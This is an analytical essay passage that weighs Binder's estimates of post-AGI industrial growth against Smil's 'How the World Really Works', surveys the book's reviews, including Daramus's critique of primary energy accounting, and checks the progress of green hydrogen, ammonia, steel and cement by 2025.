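Binder thinks a shortage of workers keeps production from growing quickly today. A country that doubled its factories would have nobody to staff the new ones, so it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and uses most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. If factories could also make their own workers, owners could use nearly everything they produce to expand. Suppose machines and buildings worth 100 units produce 70 units a year beyond what is needed to replace wear. If owners continually turn all of that into new machines and buildings, which also start producing, the total doubles in about a year.

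Binder estimates the real rate using US government tables from 2017 that record what 402 industries buy from one another. They show, for instance, how much electricity and ore it takes to make aluminum. He uses these tables and others on equipment to calculate the fastest rate at which all the necessary industries could grow together without human labor. Physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

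This calculation assumes the production methods of 2017, so it is compatible with much of what Smil says. He documents well how slowly production methods change, but that doesn't rule out fast growth in output. Steelworks could keep using blast furnaces while the amount of steel doubled and doubled again. Such growth would certainly change the world, even if Smil's "fundamentals," in the narrow sense of how people make things, hardly changed.

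Binder concedes that current AI is not close to AGI and that nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Even after AGI arrives, he thinks the economy would need several years to double its overall production for the first time, because it has few robots and not enough machine tools to build them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. He also says that material abundance would not be instant, since giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

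Estimates based on present trends are far lower. The OECD projects that AI will raise world economic output 1.3 to 3.8 percent above its expected level in 2035, which the IEA calculates would raise energy demand by 0.9 to 2.6 percent. The OECD starts from the gains that AI has brought in particular tasks and assumes a gradual spread, so its estimate doesn't cover a world where machines can do all the work. It is more relevant to the next decade than Binder's if AGI is far off, but less relevant otherwise.

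A shortage of robot factories would be an early obstacle. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot output has doubled about every three years on average, counting all kinds of robot, including drones. It can't grow much faster until companies build new factories. The supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a motor move a joint slowly and accurately, limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, some 30 times the current level. Epoch AI expects that limit to rise. Binder's scenario involves tens of millions of robots within a few years, though many would be excavators, cranes and arms rather than humanoids.

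Local opposition would also slow things down, as it does for data centers. Binder answers that builders would move to a more permissive state or country, and that governments would fear falling behind rivals that allowed robots. His answer seems plausible when the delay is a few years in one place. It is less clear that every government would allow robots, especially as Binder warns that rulers who no longer need their citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers might ignore them.

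Energy sets a firmer limit. Forethought, a research organization, made a similar case in *The industrial explosion* (2025), and a reader objected that solar-powered factories could not copy themselves as fast as Forethought suggested. A solar panel takes very roughly a year to generate the energy used to make it. Even an economy that spent all its solar power on making more panels would need about eight months to double its supply, and one that also made steel and robots would need longer. Better panels would shorten this time but not eliminate it. Binder's annual doubling is close to the limit. He discusses such thermodynamic limits in Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*.

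Binder expects an economy that gave up fossil fuels to run on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, with output doubling in closer to two years than one. Clean electricity would not stop limestone from releasing carbon dioxide when it is made into cement. If cement production kept pace with everything else, three doublings from 2025 would bring it to about 30 billion tons a year. With today's chemistry, the limestone would release around 11 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year, equal to a third of the world's fossil emissions in 2018. Avoiding those emissions would require using much less cement, capturing the gas or making cement another way.

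## How did reviewers receive the book, and were its critics right?

Most reviewers admired *How the World Really Works*, chiefly for what it teaches about food, energy and materials. Its best-known admirer, Bill Gates, put it on his summer reading list and called it a "tour de force" (Chirinos, 2022, *Bill Gates knows these 5 books are ‘pretty heavy for vacation,’*). He recommended it as an education in "numeric thinking" and highlighted the chapters on food and energy (GeekWire, *5 books Bill Gates recommends for the summer*).

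Kirkus Reviews gave the book a starred review and called it "exceptionally lucid, evenhanded." Nathaniel Rich, in the *New York Times*, read it as a plea for humility by an author who insists that nobody can act with perfect foresight. Colin Summerhayes, in *Geoscientist*, welcomed it as a reality check on the world's dependence on long-lived fossil fuel infrastructure and thought everyone should own a copy.

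Michael Edesess, reviewing the book in Advisor Perspectives, was most struck that China's first major business deal after President Nixon's 1972 visit was an order for 13 American plants to make ammonia and the fertilizer urea. He concludes that buying such machinery was the key step in lifting 800 million Chinese people out of poverty, though he grants that market reform played a part. The order is good evidence that China badly needed ammonia, but it can't show that ammonia mattered more than reform, and the deal itself followed a political opening.

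Reason's *Civilization Runs on Ammonia, Plastic, Steel, and Cement* found the book "something of a downer" for techno-optimists but praised its realism about scale. So did Joakim Book, writing for the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank.

The Publishers Weekly reviewer was much less enthusiastic, calling the book an "arcane survey" and complaining that Smil suggests no ways of dealing with the problems he describes. That isn't quite right, since Smil recommends triple windows, more durable vehicles, less food waste and less meat in rich countries. A fairer complaint would be that these remedies are few and old.

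Lloyd Alter, in Treehugger's *'How the World Really Works' Is the Latest From Vaclav Smil* (2022), thought many people had judged the book without reading it. People he admired disliked it because of an interview in the *New York Times*, and people he detested quoted it after reading the TIME excerpt. In his view, they missed Smil's call for rich countries to consume less and his argument that a lack of will hinders change more than a lack of means.

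The interview did include that call, however. In the extracts in CleanTechnica's *Vaclav Smil Gets Real On Climate Activism* (2022), Smil complains about SUVs and ever bigger houses, and proposes a rebate for small cars and a surcharge for large ones. Readers may instead have remembered his harsher remark that climate targets are "delusional."

### Was the German example misleading?

The most detailed criticism came from Iancu Daramus, who has questioned energy companies in many meetings about the emissions and economics of their projects. In *Book review*, written for the London School of Economics, Daramus (2022) objected to Smil's use of Germany as an example. Smil writes that after decades of building wind and solar power, Germany had cut the fossil share of its primary energy only from about 84 to 78 percent. Both Reason and Book repeated the example without questioning it. Daramus accepts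 the numbers but calls them highly misleading because most of the primary energy in fossil fuels ends up as waste heat.

A coal plant that is 40 percent efficient burns 100 units of coal to deliver 40 units of electricity. A wind farm that delivers the same 40 units replaces all 100 units of coal, but many statisticians record its contribution as 40. Wind power therefore looks less important than the coal it displaces.

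This matters for reading the German figures. Suppose a country uses 1,000 units of primary energy, 840 of them fossil, and wind replaces coal power until the fossil share is 78 percent. Coal use falls by 113 units and wind supplies another 45, so fossil fuel use falls by 13 percent. A reader who saw only the fossil shares, 84 and 78 percent, and assumed that total energy use had stayed the same would infer a fall of 7 percent.

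Germany was also closing nuclear plants during this period. Statisticians usually count nuclear power by the heat the reactor produces, which is about three times its electricity output. When wind replaces nuclear power, the recorded energy total shrinks and the fossil share rises without any increase in fossil fuel use.

Smil had less excuse for this than most writers, because he considers useful energy the more revealing measure. Daramus points out that the book refers to a chart of these losses, but only to discuss how much more efficient fossil fuel use has become. Still, a cut of 13 percent in two decades would be slow, and Reason puts the cost to Germans at around $400 billion.

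Daramus's own comparison errs in the other direction and overstates the progress of clean energy. He uses electricity, 38 percent of which came from clean sources worldwide in 2021. Wind and solar supplied only 10 percent, and most of the remaining clean electricity came from older technologies such as hydroelectric dams and nuclear plants. His measure also leaves out every use of fossil fuels other than generating electricity.

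The objection hardly affects Smil's worldwide figure of 82 percent, which matches the Energy Institute's count for 2022. In that count, the institute already credited wind and solar power with the fuel a power station would have burned to produce the same electricity.

It also weakens his argument about materials much less. Coal power stations lose most of their heat, which gives wind power an advantage, but a cement kiln needs the heat itself, so electricity would have to replace the fuel almost unit for unit. The advantage can disappear when the fuel is an ingredient. When wind power splits water, the hydrogen available for making ammonia or steel contains only about two-thirds of the energy used. Making cement also releases carbon dioxide from limestone, however the energy is counted.

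Daramus also accuses Smil of neglecting rates of change. In 2021 wind and solar met 10 percent of the world's electricity demand but 30 percent of its growth. That still left room for fossil fuel use to grow, and The New Yorker's *Vaclav Smil and the Value of Doubt* (2024) cites Smil's figure that fossil fuel consumption rose by 45 percent in the first two decades of the century. But Daramus was right that the trend mattered. According to the energy think tank Ember, wind and solar output grew by more than world electricity demand did in the first half of 2025. Nobody could have predicted this from a 20-year average alone.

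### Did green steel, hydrogen and ammonia arrive?

Daramus wrote in 2022 that "green steel, hydrogen and ammonia are coming." By 2025 they had started to arrive, in very small amounts.

Hydrogen matters most because the other two depend on it. Smil estimated green hydrogen production at 0.4 million tons for 2024, compared with about 95 million tons made from hydrocarbons. He thought steel and ammonia would need nearly 150 million tons in 2050. In its 2025 hydrogen review, the IEA expected low-emissions output of about 1 million tons that year, still less than 1 percent of the total. The IEA's definition is broader than Smil's, since it includes hydrogen from fossil fuels when the producer captures the carbon dioxide.

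By then, companies had committed to projects that would bring low-emissions output to a little over 4 million tons by 2030. They had announced much more, but the IEA's total for announced projects had fallen within a year from 49 to 37 million tons. Even if all 4 million tons were green, output would have to grow by about 20 percent a year from 2030 to 2050 to reach Smil's figure.

The clearest start on replacing fossil fuels has been in ammonia production. In 2025 the Chinese company Envision opened a plant in Inner Mongolia that can make 320,000 tons a year with wind and solar power. Matching the world's current ammonia output would take about 600 such plants. A larger project at Neom in Saudi Arabia, with a planned capacity of 1.2 million tons a year, was still under construction in 2025.

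Efforts to cut emissions from steelmaking have gone worse. In June 2025 ArcelorMittal, one of the world's largest steelmakers, dropped plans to convert two German steelworks, despite a government offer of 1.3 billion euros. Stegra, which was building a large hydrogen-based steelworks in northern Sweden, had to look for more money in 2025 to finish it.

Hydrogen can't stop limestone from releasing carbon dioxide in the kiln, which is cement producers' main problem, so they have turned to capturing the gas. Heidelberg Materials opened the first full-scale capture plant at a cement works in Brevik, Norway, in June 2025. It can capture 400,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year, about half of what the works emits. Limestone in cement kilns worldwide releases more than 3,000 times what the plant can capture.

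These results fit Smil's expectations better than Daramus's, though they aren't a full test. Daramus gave no date or quantity, and three years is a short time in an industry where a single plant can take that long to build. The German steel plans also failed because of cost. ArcelorMittal blamed expensive energy and the lack of affordable green hydrogen, and governments can address both if they are willing to pay.

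Reason's review was hopeful about new companies. Brimstone, an American startup, proposes to make cement from calcium silicate rock, which contains no carbon. If this works cheaply on a large scale, it would eliminate the process emissions that make cement so hard to decarbonize, and Smil's argument about limestone would be much weaker. But as of 2025, Brimstone had not opened a commercial plant.

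Reason also cites the Canadian company Hydrofuels, whose claim that it could make carbon-free ammonia at a tenth of the usual cost is hard to believe. Making a ton of ammonia from air and water takes more than 5 megawatt-hours of energy even with perfect equipment. If ordinary ammonia costs $400 a ton, Hydrofuels could spend only $40, so it would have to buy electricity for less than $8 a megawatt-hour and spend nothing on anything else. Reason concedes that steel remains "a tough nut to crack."

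### Does Smil ignore the cost of failing to decarbonize?

Smil describes himself as a scientist with no agenda. Daramus doesn't believe him, and notes that the book rarely mentions anything "green" without scorn or indifference. Rich, who liked the book much more, also thinks Smil's "impartial scientist persona slips" when he sneers at environmentalists.

Daramus has a better argument than the complaint about Smil's scornful tone, which doesn't make his numbers wrong. Drawing on the philosopher Richard Rudner, he argues that scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough to accept a claim, and that this depends partly on how bad it would be to get it wrong. Smil's choice of what to compare can also affect the result. For example, he contrasts deaths from terrorism with deaths from car crashes to show that people fear the wrong things. Daramus replies that road deaths can't multiply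 several hundred times in one year, as American deaths from terrorism did in 2001, so an average from quiet years is a poor guide to the danger of terrorism.

Kopecky (2024) makes a similar complaint in *Vaclav Smil Is Fed Up*, a profile in the Canadian magazine The Walrus. He objects to the book's claim that full decarbonization by 2050 is now conceivable only with "unthinkable global economic retreat." Kopecky agrees that the task is enormous, but says Smil doesn't address the equally unthinkable consequences of failing at it.

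Kopecky is right about that sentence, because it is a judgment about cost as well as engineering, and whether a cost is too high depends on what the money would buy. Smil does take climate change seriously, as Alter and Book both point out, but acknowledging a danger is different from weighing it against the cost of avoiding it. Still, we can use the damage from failure only to judge how much it would be worth spending to help companies replace their furnaces faster, not how fast they could do it.

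The climate activist Bill McKibben made the point more sharply in *Who gets to define reality*, his reply to the 2022 interview. He argues that earlier energy transitions could take a century because nothing terrible would happen if they did, whereas physics now sets the deadline. Yet he concedes that halving emissions by 2030 was at the edge of what was technically possible and almost certainly not politically possible. He and Smil therefore disagreed less about what would happen than about whether to set goals the world would probably miss. McKibben thinks pushing for them brings change sooner. Smil told his interviewer that people give up when they miss a goal, and that he favors only realistic goals. Neither offers much evidence about how people respond to such goals.

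When the same interviewer pressed Smil on whether climate change was a catastrophe, he replied, as quoted in The New Atlantis, that "we do have a problem" but that the world would not end by next Monday. He also named malnutrition and the possibility of nuclear war as urgent problems. His point about priorities is reasonable, but McKibben answers that heat is already damaging harvests, so climate change and hunger are not separate problems.

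In September 2023, at a Vancouver lecture that Shell and other oil and gas interests had sponsored, Kopecky asked Smil whether America's industrial effort in the Second World War showed that societies can change much faster than their recent past suggests. Smil said the two cases were not comparable. "Where is the mortal danger?" he asked. Kopecky admits that climate change poses no immediate threat like that of an invading army, but a slow danger can still do more damage in the end. Smil's answer explains why people may not act quickly, but it doesn't show that acting quickly would be wrong.

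Several critics worry about who benefits from Smil's arguments. Daramus recalls asking energy companies about particular projects and being told that "we can't stop fossil fuels overnight." Kopecky thinks Smil has become an unwitting spokesman for the industry. Smil complained to Kopecky that journalists always misrepresent his claims. Smil's arguments aren't false just because oil companies like them, but they don't settle whether a particular oil field should go ahead.

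### Did reviewers examine his claims about AI?

None of the nine reviewers discussed here tested Smil's claims about AI. Kirkus, Publishers Weekly and Reason didn't mention them. Alter quoted Smil's line that no AI will end our dependence on fossil fuels, and Mosby Perrow, in the *Energy Law Journal*, quoted the one about apocalypse and singularity, but neither discussed whether Smil was right.

Summerhayes went further than the book when he wrote that AI "is not the answer, it's a distraction." He gave no reason, and Smil's statement leaves open whether AI could help engineers use less fossil fuel.

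One review listed the belief that all-encompassing AI is close among the "delusions" that Smil exposes, and added that most of these hopes "cannot physically be done." That may be true of ending fossil fuel use within nine years, but tonnages of steel and cement can't show that a machine will never match human intelligence.

Edesess wrote the most about the digital side of the argument, and he simply agreed with it. Daramus, the most thorough critic, mentioned AI mainly for comparison, noting that venture capital for climate technology was growing three times as fast as that for AI. This comparison soon became outdated when the data center boom began.

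The reviewers had some excuse, since most of them wrote before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The later profiles have the same gap. Kopecky's doesn't discuss AI. The New Yorker's reports Smil's complaint that people expect digitization and AI to bring exponential growth to solar cells, batteries, electric cars and urban farming, but doesn't test it. Smil says such growth can't continue forever, which is true of anything physical. But solar cells are an awkward example, because by Reason's figures the cost of solar power fell by 80 percent in the decade before his book came out.
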